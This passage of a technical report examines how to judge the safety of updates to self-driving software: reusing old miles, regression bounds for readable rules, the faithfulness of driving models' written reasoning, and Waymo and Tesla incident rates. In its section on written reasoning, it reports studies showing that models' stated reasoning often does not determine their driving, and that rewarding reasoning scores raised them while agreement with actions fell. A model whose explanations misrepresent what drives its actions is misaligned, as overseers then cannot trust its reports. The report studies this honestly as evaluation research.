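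Regulators already accept intermediate arguments. American medical-device rules allow a claim that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, and European railways use a similar standard. In 2020, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues proposed a conservative Bayesian version for software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They note that engineers have long used the failure history of older systems to assess new mechanical ones, but that this is harder with software. Their method starts from a belief that the replacement is better than the old system, or at least no worse. According to Salako and Zhao, researchers extended the method in 2021 to more general claims of improvement.

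Zhao and colleagues turned the belief into a calculation for self-driving cars. Let $X$ be the old version's rate of fatal events and $Y$ the new version's. The assessor has a confidence of $\theta$ that $X$ meets the engineering goal, as before, and a confidence of $\phi$ that $Y \le X$. The worst joint prior then has three points:

- with probability $1-\phi$, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just worse than the claim allows;
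- with probability $1-\theta$, both versions are just worse than the claim allows;
- with the remaining probability, $\theta+\phi-1$, both versions exactly meet the goal.

Miles the old version drove without a failure are evidence against the second possibility, that both versions are bad. Only driving the new version can provide evidence against the first, that the update broke a good system.

The next table uses the earlier values, with $\theta$ at 90% and the human fatality rate as the claim. The middle column applies the formula of Zhao and colleagues with no old miles, and the last column gives their results.

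| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed with no old miles | New miles needed after 69 million clean old miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | None |
| 99% | About 79 million | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 190 million | About 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old version's miles reduce the new miles needed by about 60 million. At 80% confidence, the reduction is roughly 20 million, and the developer still needs more than twice as many miles as the old version did. The requirement rises even though the assessor thinks the new version is probably at least as safe, because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied directly to the old version. In the worst case, that confidence is only 70% for the new version.

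A developer can't solve the problem with a longer record from the old version either. At 80%, the formula requires at least about 160 million new miles, however far the old version has driven. At 99%, it requires no new miles once the old version has driven about 93 million clean miles, but it requires them again once that record passes about 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues describe this as "too good to be true". The better the old record is, the more of the remaining doubt is about whether the update made the policy worse.

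### When the new version is worse

If the developer in this example were fully confident that the new version was no worse, it would release the update without driving any new miles. If the update had actually raised the rate of fatal events to 10 times the human rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have its first fatal event after a little over two weeks on average. Until then, the calculation would still give 95% confidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

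At 99%, an update that bad would cause at least one fatal event in the 19 million new miles about 87% of the time. An update with twice the human rate would cause none about 66% of the time, so the test would usually miss it.

The rule of three applies to updates as well as miles, so a developer relying on its track record alone would also need about 300 updates in a row that did not make the system worse to justify a confidence of 99%. Judging each update would require enough driving to detect a worse one, which is the original problem.

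Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the approach on a simpler change, from winter to summer driving with the same vehicle in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the driving in winter and 9% in summer, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no worse. For the claim that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000, a record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaces about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

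A developer can check that belief by counting rainy days, dark hours and other vehicles. After a software patch, the policy may behave differently on the same roads, and these counts would not show the change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work, so a developer should not apply their exchange rate of about eight old scenarios for one new one to a patch.

### Can old miles count for a retrained network?

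The main objection to reusing miles driven before the patch is that the usual reasons for thinking a change was harmless don't apply to machine learning. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and check the new code against its requirements, but they can't do either in the same way for a retrained network. Zhao and colleagues accept that the risk of a harmful update is greater for systems with large learned parts.

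One reply is to base the argument on a part that is not learned. Many designs include a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. If it catches nearly all dangerous errors by the learned core, the accident rate may change little when the core changes, and miles driven before the change remain relevant. But retraining the core changes which errors the subsystem has to catch. A subsystem that only prevents collisions would also do nothing about a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

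Developers can also try to justify a higher $\phi$ before release. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated simulation, regression tests (scenes the old version handled and the new one must handle too) and verification of safety constraints. These can rule out many ways an update might have made the policy worse, but only in the situations they cover. Zhao and colleagues also consider restricting training so that every update improves safety, but they describe a sound argument for this as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

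Whether miles driven before the patch still count also depends on the type of patch. A restriction that keeps cars off freeways leaves the network unchanged, so earlier miles on city streets are still evidence about the same policy, provided the mix of city driving is similar. A new rule in ordinary code also leaves the weights unchanged but may bring the car into situations it used to avoid. The case for restarting the count is strongest after thorough retraining. Salako and Muhammad (2026) limit their results to the periods between significant updates unless an assessor extends the model to account for the change.

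A developer can also limit the harm from a mistaken belief by releasing the patch to a few cars first. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe driving supports a somewhat larger next stage. However, a small release collects evidence slowly. If 5% of a fleet that drives four million miles a week receives the new version, those cars drive 200,000 miles in the first week. With no failures, that rules out only rates above 15 per million miles, which is 75 times the error's old rate of two in 10 million miles.

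## Is a fix to an interpretable system easier to verify?

A fix to a readable rule is easier to verify than a retrained model, because engineers can list the situations in which the rule now acts differently and test only those. This can set a limit on regressions without the billions of miles of driving that might otherwise be needed. It does not limit errors in the learned perception that feeds the rule. The reasoning that some driving models write out helps much less with verification, because it often has little influence on the car's path.

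### How much of each system a person can inspect

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, uses separate models for sensing, planning and acting. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) explains that the planner must also obey safety rules called RSS, which encode principles the system does not have to learn. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that a slower reasoning layer can make the car yield more readily or avoid overtaking, but the planner still computes the path.

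Waymo's components also pass learned numerical codes to one another, so the planner receives more than the readable objects and road elements. Waymo calls its onboard validation layer separate and independent, but also describes it as AI-based. Waymo says the component that generates the car's paths also generates signals for validating them. One perception error could therefore affect both a path and the check on it.

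The evidence about Tesla is thinner and mostly secondhand. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design after finding it hard to write human values into rules, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Teslarati reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described tools for making the network interpretable, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D. In 2024, the London company Wayve presented LINGO-2, a model that drives and comments on its driving. That is too long ago to judge with confidence how interpretable Wayve's current software is.

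NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a sentence of reasoning before they produce a path.

| Design | What a person can inspect | Closest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | The rules and their inputs | Mobileye's RSS rules, as one part of a larger system |
| Modular system with learned parts | What passes between the modules | Mobileye |
| End-to-end network with readable intermediate outputs | Objects, road elements or a 3D scene | Waymo, probably Tesla |
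| End-to-end network that writes out its reasoning | The text and the path | Alpamayo, Wayve's LINGO-2 |

Most of these descriptions come from companies promoting their own designs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. NVIDIA markets Alpamayo's written reasoning as a way for engineers to audit exactly why the model made a decision.

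### What a located cause lets a developer rule out

Suppose a hand-written rule moves a stopped car forward whenever the system judges that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The car then drives off in front of a school bus with its stop arm out. Engineers trace the error to this rule and add an exception that keeps the car stopped if the system detects active school-bus signals.

The patched rule has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the car has stopped, whether the system classifies the car as blocking a priority vehicle, and whether it detects active school-bus signals. The old and new versions behave differently in only one of the eight possible combinations, when all three answers are yes.

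Let $D$ be the set of situations with that combination. Until a trip enters $D$, both versions receive the same inputs and make the same decisions, so a trip that never enters $D$ goes the same way under both. Every regression must therefore begin in $D$. If $e_D$ is how often the cars enter $D$ per mile and $h$ is the probability that the new behavior then leads to a new failure, the regression rate $N$ satisfies

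$$N \le e_D\,h.$$

Suppose the fleet's records show that $D$ occurs once per million miles. The developer stages or simulates 3,000 such cases, and staying stopped leads to no serious collisions. By the rule of three, $h$ is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the patch adds less than one serious collision per billion miles. To show the same by driving alone, the fleet would need to drive three billion miles without a serious collision, which would take more than 14 years at four million miles a week.

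Miles driven before the patch count in full here, because they measure how often the cars enter $D$, and the patch cannot change how a car drives before it enters $D$. The argument also gives the developer a reason to believe that the new version is no worse, which was only an assumption in the calculations about reusing old miles.

The list of changed cases is useful in itself because engineers can decide before release whether each change is right, even in situations the fleet has never encountered. In one of the cases in $D$, a car has stopped for a school bus and is blocking an ambulance, and the patched car would stay put.

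### What the argument leaves open

The rule acts on what the perception system reports, which may be wrong. Suppose the old version wrongly drove off once per million miles. The patched version can still drive off in front of the bus if the perception system misses the bus's signals. If it misses them in 2% of these cases, 0.02 failures per million miles remain. The developer can't learn the miss rate by reading the rule. They have to measure it on real buses, and need about 150 encounters without a miss to show that it is below 2%.

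A miss rate averaged over all school buses could also understate the remaining failures. Glare or a parked truck might cause the system both to misjudge whether the car is blocking the bus and to miss the stop arm. If perception misses the signals in 20% of the cases where the system classifies the car as blocking the bus, ten times as many failures remain as the average implies.

The argument also stops being valid when the developer retrains any component that feeds the rule. Even though the rule is unchanged, the cars may enter $D$ more often, or perception may miss more stop arms.

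A developer can also apply a version of this argument to an opaque system by running the old and new networks on the same recorded drives and marking the first moment at which their decisions differ. The inequality still holds, with $e_D$ as a measured rate. But retraining may shift almost every path by a few centimeters, so the developer has to choose which differences matter. Ten million recorded miles will also probably contain no example of a disagreement that arises once in a billion miles. For a readable rule, the list of changed combinations is complete even if some of them have never occurred.

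### The school-bus filing as a test

Waymo's recall filing to NHTSA for the school-bus error supports part of the case for interpretability. Waymo's engineers traced the error to a mistaken judgment that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, and the company approved a hotfix 38 days after the first known event. Such a diagnosis is much easier if the system represents that judgment separately. No public account attributes a later violation to this cause, so the fix may have worked for the failure mode it targeted.

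According to the same filing, the feature for clearing the way caused this error only after a new prediction method gave it wrong inputs. Engineers who reviewed only the feature's own logic, as in the worked example, would have found no change.

The remedy changed a priority, and the filing does not mention correcting the predictions. If the predictions are still wrong, a car could wrongly judge that it is blocking another vehicle and move off when it should wait for some other reason, such as a police officer's signal. The same release included other changes, so the two versions differed in more situations than the change of priority explains. A limit on regressions would have to cover all of those situations.

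Finding one cause also did not rule out others, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer that preceded the January violation. Waymo's diagnosis may well have been correct, but it supported a prediction about one failure mode, not about how often its cars would pass school buses.

### Whether written reasoning matches the driving

Engineers could find the cause of an error even in an end-to-end network if the model's written reasoning showed what determined its path. But some designs generate the text and the path separately from the same visual features, partly because long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that the text in these designs may not have caused the action it accompanies.

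Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by changing the decision stated in each model's written reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and having the model compute a path from the edited text. Any new wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then compared the remaining shift with the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

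The table shows results for three models on the same real driving events. The last column counts only scenes in which the unedited text stated a move left or right.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text, relative to blanking the cameras | Effect of rewriting the decision, relative to blanking the cameras | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
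| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA, which was also tested in the hidden-pedestrian experiments, usually drove a path that matched its text. But deleting the text moved the path more than twice as far as rewriting the stated decision did. The text mostly described the path without determining it. For a fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

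In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, rewriting the decision in the model's text moved the end of the path about two meters more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a great deal on the road. This effect looks small next to that of blanking the cameras, partly because blanking them is such a drastic change. Yet the model produced nearly the same path with the text deleted.

The Alpamayo paths ended on the stated side about half the time, as expected by chance. This may overstate the mismatch because the test used only the end of each path. A car that nudges right around a truck and returns to its lane can still end up on the left if the road bends left.

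Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report an even weaker link between reasoning and path for Alpamayo-1.5. When they replaced its reasoning with texts that recommended incompatible maneuvers, its path did not change. But they ran this test on only one scene. Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events, so their study is better evidence that the text has some influence.

Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models questions about cause and effect, such as what the car would do if the light turned red. The accuracy of their answers barely correlated with the accuracy of their paths ($r = -0.1$), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

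The text reflects changes in the scene more reliably. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that the text had given as the reason for a model's action, the new text never mentioned that object. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

After a patch, a developer could easily mistake better written reasoning for better driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model, shows how this can happen in an experiment with a small version. Training that rewarded only good reasoning raised the reasoning score from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, while the measure of agreement between the written reasoning and the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement, that measure rose to 0.85.

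A model rewarded for agreement between its text and its path can learn to describe a path it would have taken anyway, so the reward does not prove that the text controls the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training the driving model on a separate model's score of how faithful the reasoning is. After each patch, a developer using such a score would still need to edit the text and check that the path changes.

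### Whether explanations help people repair faults

An accurate explanation of a system doesn't always lead to a successful repair. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a language model the weights of tiny networks that play a repeated game. The model worked out a network's complete strategy in 62 of 66 attempts. Given a network with one planted fault, it located the fault in 5 of 18 attempts and repaired the network in 4.

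Only two attempts both diagnosed the fault correctly and repaired it. Two of the four repairs succeeded without a correct diagnosis, and three of the five correct diagnoses did not lead to a repair. The result may not carry over to driving policies, which have millions or billions of weights instead of 1,218, and engineers work differently from a language model. Still, it is a reason to test a patch even when the diagnosis is convincing, and not to treat a successful patch as proof of the diagnosis.

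Finding the cause of a driving decision is also hard when the whole scene is visible. Chembu and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to mark which objects were influencing a car in recorded scenes. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 results, and 90% of the corrections changed whether an object was marked as a cause. Most often, the reviewers decided that an object the model had marked as a cause was irrelevant. A patch based on such an error could make a car respond to an irrelevant object.

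Experiments with people using much simpler systems give mixed results. In 2015, Todd Kulesza and colleagues found that people who saw explanations from a text classifier corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the inner workings of a model that predicts apartment prices were worse at noticing its large errors, perhaps because there was too much information to take in. Neither study involved engineers repairing a driving policy.

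*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) separates discovering failures from resolving them, and explanations may help only with resolving them. A readable rule helps engineers fix an error they have found, but it doesn't help them predict which unusual scenes the perception system will misread next.

### Readable models or measured performance

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it, because if it were, the original model would be unnecessary. If one explanation in ten is wrong, users can't tell which ones to trust. She recommends models whose own calculations people can follow, and disputes the common belief that such models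 must be less accurate.

The results for written reasoning in driving models fit Rudin's warning well. Her alternative suits a planner whose inputs are distances, speeds and detected signals. It is harder to apply to camera images, where individual pixels have no meaning a person could check. She points to image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but nobody has shown that this is enough for driving in traffic.

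Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2018 interview with *Wired* that people can't explain most of their own decisions either, and that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform rather than by whether they can explain themselves. In 2020 he asked whether an AI surgeon that can't explain itself but cures 90% of patients should be illegal if a human surgeon who can explain cures 80%. The philosopher Alex John London has made a similar argument about medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

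NVIDIA's experiment gives Hinton's view some support. When the company added the reward for agreement between text and path, close encounters with other road users rose from 5.8% to 6.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate fell to 3.7% when NVIDIA rewarded safety directly, although agreement dropped a little.

But the failure rate of a driving policy patched last week is unknown, unlike the cure rate of Hinton's surgeon. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, whereas a fleet usually gets its next patch before it has driven enough miles to measure rare, serious failures. Performance is the right standard for these failures too, but the developer must decide whether to release the patch before it can measure them on the road. A readable rule can reduce what is still unknown at that point.

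## How should incident rates be compared when both systems keep being patched?

A fair comparison counts all of each system's incidents under a stated set of software versions and divides by the miles driven or encounters handled under those versions. After a patch, a new count starts for the new version, but earlier incidents stay in the old version's record. Companies rarely publish rates this way. Their totals usually combine many versions, so these totals describe a fleet's past better than its current software.

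### The ratio of two rates

Suppose Fleet A has six incidents in 10 million miles and Fleet B has three in the same distance. The rate ratio is 2. (Tesla uses the same measure in Tesla's *Article 39*, where a ratio of 0.25 means a rate 75% below the baseline.)

To find how far chance could have shifted this ratio, take the nine incidents as given and ask how they would divide between the fleets. If the true ratio is $R$ and the fleets drove $n_A$ and $n_B$ miles, each incident belongs to Fleet A with probability

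$$p = \frac{R\,n_A}{R\,n_A + n_B}.$$

If the fleets drive equal miles and are equally safe, $p$ is one half, and Fleet A would have six or more of the nine incidents about 25% of the time. The exact 95% interval contains every $p$ that gives at least a 2.5% chance of six or more incidents and at least a 2.5% chance of six or fewer. Here it runs from 0.30 to 0.93, so Fleet A's true rate could be from about 0.4 to 12 times Fleet B's. Waymo uses the same binomial method for the intervals around its published crash reductions.

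At these rates, each fleet would need to drive roughly 80 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a true twofold difference. That takes 20 weeks at four million miles a week. If either developer changes its software in that time, its fleet no longer has a single rate to measure.

The interval is also too narrow when several incidents come from one event, as when three Waymo cars entered the same closure on US Route 101.

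### Why fixed incidents stay in the record

Suppose that Fleet B's developer patches the cause of two of its three incidents and deletes both from the count because they "have been fixed". The count becomes six against one, and the ratio rises from 2 to 6, with an interval from 0.7 to about 280. Fleet B's apparent incident rate falls to a third of what it was, although neither fleet has driven any farther.

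Fleet A's developer has presumably been patching too. If it also excluded five of its six incidents because the errors had been patched, the fleets would look equally safe. Developers try to fix every serious error they find, so a company that consistently excluded patched errors would report almost no incidents, however often its cars failed.

Deleting an incident is justified only if the patch removed the whole failure mode and introduced no regressions. It also discards evidence about modes that haven't appeared yet. If Fleet B's three incidents had three different causes, the Good–Turing estimate from earlier puts the rate of failures from unseen modes at three per 10 million miles. That estimate is very rough with so few incidents, but it implies that even perfect fixes to all three errors would leave the failure rate about the same.

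A claim that Fleet B has a lower incident rate needs evidence from after the patch. Suppose both deleted incidents were entries into closed lanes, and the fleet then drives another 10 million miles.

| Fleet B | Miles | Entries into closed lanes | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 10 million | 2 | 1 |
| After the patch | 10 million | 0 | 2 |

The new version's measured rate is two incidents per 10 million miles, twice what the deletion implied. The absence of closed-lane entries is weak evidence that the patch worked, because it would happen a quarter of the time even if the patch had done nothing. The evidence would be even weaker if the cars had stayed off freeways since the patch.

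If the patch left all other failure modes unchanged, the developer can combine the other incidents from both periods. That gives three in 20 million miles, which lowers the estimate to 1.5 per 10 million miles. But if the patch caused either of the two new incidents, the developer can't justify combining the periods, and the estimate returns to 2 per 10 million miles. A company that wants credit for a fix therefore has to publish both the exposure to the corrected error and every new incident from any cause.

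### Which version a fleet's rate describes

When a company adds up incidents and miles across versions, the result is an average weighted by mileage. If version $v$ drove $n_v$ miles at a rate of $\lambda_v$, the pooled rate is on average

$$\frac{\sum_v n_v \lambda_v}{\sum_v n_v}.$$

Waymo's safety page pools all software releases across 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so the resulting incident rate may not match that of any single release. Waymo says it pools releases because splitting the miles reduces statistical power and because researchers who study automatic emergency braking routinely group several manufacturers' systems together. Pooling suits Waymo's aim of measuring how its service has changed safety compared with human driving. The company assesses the safety of a new release separately, using internal tests before deployment.

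Waymo's own figures show how much pooling older and newer miles can obscure. Its rate of 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle per million miles implies about 79 such crashes. The page also uses an older total of 34 crashes in 71.1 million miles as a worked example. Subtracting the older total leaves about 45 crashes in the most recent 200 million miles.

| Miles included | Airbag crashes per million miles |
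|---|---|
| First 71 million | 0.48 |
| Following 200 million | 0.22 |
| All miles, pooled | 0.29 |
| All miles, with the first 71 million at half weight | 0.26 |

The early rate was about 2.1 times the later one, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.4. Better software is a plausible reason for the drop, but Waymo may also have changed how it classifies crashes, and the operational profile certainly changed. In its June 2026 update, Waymo reported that it had recently connected its San Francisco Bay Area service and added airport trips.

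Here the pooled rate makes recent driving look worse than it was. It can also hide a bad update. Suppose the next release has twice the recent rate and causes four airbag crashes in eight million miles instead of two. The pooled rate would be 0.30 instead of 0.29. The release's own record would show the jump more clearly, but four or more crashes would happen by chance about one time in nine even if the underlying rate had not changed. A separate rate for each version is the right measure, but it is based on very little data.

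Giving recent miles more weight is a compromise. Tesla does this for the driver-assistance system it sells to car owners by using only the most recent 12 months, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. A smoother rule would halve a mile's weight for every six months of its age. Any such rule can be adjusted to make a fleet look safer, so whoever makes the comparison should choose the rule before seeing the results and use the same one for both companies.

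An analyst can use a change-point model to help decide from the data how much of the old record to keep. The model assumes that the rate stays constant except at certain dates, such as major releases, and the analyst tests whether separate rates explain the counts much better than a single rate. For Waymo's two periods, the best pair of rates makes the observed counts about 185 times as probable as the best single rate. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, but an improvement this large would rarely occur by chance. However, the boundary between those periods is the date of an old total, not of a release. An analyst who tried hundreds of dates and kept the best would need a stricter test.

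### Where interpretability can enter

Greater confidence that a patch worked may be justified when the system is interpretable, for the reasons in the previous section. The developer should state that confidence openly as a prior belief about the new version, which can then be revised using data from new driving. The old incidents still count in full towards the estimate of the old version's rate.

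Let $M$ be the number of incidents per 10 million miles from the patched mode before the fix, and $O$ the number from all other modes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a patch either removes its whole mode, with probability $\theta$, or does nothing. Without regressions, the expected rate after the patch is

$$O + (1-\theta)\,M.$$

Suppose Fleet A has six incidents and Fleet B has three. Fleet A uses readable rules, and its operator can show that nine of its last ten comparable fixes held. Fleet B retrains an opaque network, and five of its last ten fixes held. Using the share of comparable fixes that held as the standard for both fleets, $\theta$ is 90% for Fleet A and 50% for Fleet B. As before, two of Fleet B's three incidents came from the patched failure mode. The table shows two possibilities for Fleet A, with incidents counted per 10 million miles.

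| Fleet A's incidents | Expected rate, Fleet A | Expected rate, Fleet B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the patched mode, one other | 1.5 | 2.0 | Fleet A |
| Two from the patched mode, four others | 4.2 | 2.0 | Fleet B |

The prior reverses the ranking in the first case but not in the second, because there we would still count four incidents from other causes against Fleet A even if we were certain the fix worked.

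The reversal is fragile because it requires $\theta$ to be above 80% for Fleet A, and nine successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 56%. Regressions of more than 0.5 per 10 million miles would also eliminate Fleet A's lead. These figures are also only best guesses, because the counts of six and three were already too small to rank the fleets.

If nine out of ten of Fleet B's retraining fixes had held, it would deserve the same 90% credit, whether or not anyone could read its network. The credit depends on how often past fixes held, so interpretability matters only if it makes fixes succeed more often.

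The prior also loses influence as miles accumulate. Suppose both fleets drive 10 million miles without a recurrence and the other modes continue as before. In the first case, the expected rates become about 1.0 for Fleet A and 1.2 for Fleet B. Using a prior of 50% instead of 90% for Fleet A would barely change its expected rate. Under the model, another failure from the patched mode in Fleet A would mean that the patch had done nothing, and the fleet's expected rate would return to six.

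### Waymo's published rates

The figures below cover all 271.3 million of Waymo's miles, in incidents per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal rule on crashes involving automated driving. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the injury reduction would still be about 74%.

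Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The 0.41 figure comes from about three crashes and is consistent with any rate from 0.1 to 1.2, so the increase to today's 0.67 is not evidence that the cars got worse. The next study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

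The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. Its researchers took the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private property and crashes with the automation switched off. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo had 64 such police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Because 64 is a small number, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 59% and 75% from chance alone.

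IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82%. Results varied more by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and the gap between them shows how much a headline percentage depends on those choices.

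Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Under the rule of three, showing that a system matches the human fatality rate takes 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total is now close to that, but many versions of its software drove those miles.

### Tesla's published rates

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covers January 22 to October 18, 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* puts the distance driven with no supervisor in the car at 3.1 million miles, across six cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla reports no injuries, no deployed airbags and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments over the same distance. That estimate uses local police data, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026).

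Tesla's record of no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is good compared with the human benchmark, but it doesn't show whether Tesla's injury crash rate is higher or lower than Waymo's. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about two over that distance and have about a 12% chance of none. The 95% interval for the ratio of Tesla's rate to Waymo's runs from zero to about 1.8.

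The total also leaves out a large part of Tesla's testing. It excludes miles with safety monitors in the car and miles in steering-wheel-equipped test versions of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. It also leaves out service in the San Francisco Bay Area because a safety driver sits behind the wheel there. But at least one of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports in NHTSA's file involves a car with a monitor on board, so dividing 43 by 3.1 million miles would combine crashes and miles from different sets of trips.

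The same mismatch makes the trend hard to interpret. In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Its unsupervised total had grown about eightfold by October, while crash reports rose only from 22 to 43. But *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without knowing the monitored miles.

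An earlier estimate shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin over about eight months. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) notes that the service started with human safety monitors. Grzelewski's *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (2026) reports that the news site Electrek put the distance at roughly 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares this rate with two figures for human drivers. The robotaxi rate was four times Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles and nearly nine times another figure of one crash per 500,000 miles.

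The larger ratio probably mixes units. One crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, which Waymo's page gives as 1.9 per million miles. But a crash usually involves more than one vehicle, and a fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the matching national figure is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using it reduces the ratio to about five. That ratio still compares police-reported crashes with federal reports, which include some bumps that ordinary drivers wouldn't report. Across Tesla's 43 reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

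Outsiders could check such cases if they could read the crash narratives. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla was withholding its narratives as confidential business information. AutoGuide could describe four later Cybercab crashes in the Austin service, including one in which a car drove over a curb with a passenger inside. But Tesla redacted the narratives of four test-fleet crashes, one of them at 53 mph.

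Tesla's claims about the system it sells to owners need to be assessed separately because a human driver supervises that system. A June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) criticizes Tesla for comparing its own airbag crashes with the broader federal category of crashes in which a vehicle was towed. The letter also objects that Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. Tesla acknowledges that differences in data collection may bias its US average in either direction, but maintains that the safety benefit is large.

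A fleet's reported crash rate could have fallen in 2025 with no change to its software, because an amendment to the reporting rules took effect that year. Companies previously had to report very minor contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, but the amendment added a damage threshold. Airbag deployments are a more reliable basis for comparison over time because the threshold doesn't affect them.

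### Why these two fleets can't isolate interpretability

Even if both companies published perfect data and Waymo's rate were half of Tesla's, interpretability would be only one of many possible reasons. The fleets differ in sensors, cities, speeds, hours of service, remote assistance and years of development. Waymo has also driven nearly 90 times as many miles without a driver. With only one fleet of each kind, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of these differences.

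The two companies also make a poor contrast because, judging from public descriptions, both use learned systems with some readable intermediate outputs.

A developer could run a much better test within one fleet by installing two planners, one readable and one opaque, on identical cars in the same city and choosing at random which planner each car runs each day. Traffic and weather would then be similar for both planners on average. To test whether fixes to the readable planner hold more often, the developer would have to patch both planners for the same errors and count recurrences and regressions in each. The result would apply only to those two planners.

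### A low crash rate and a repeated violation

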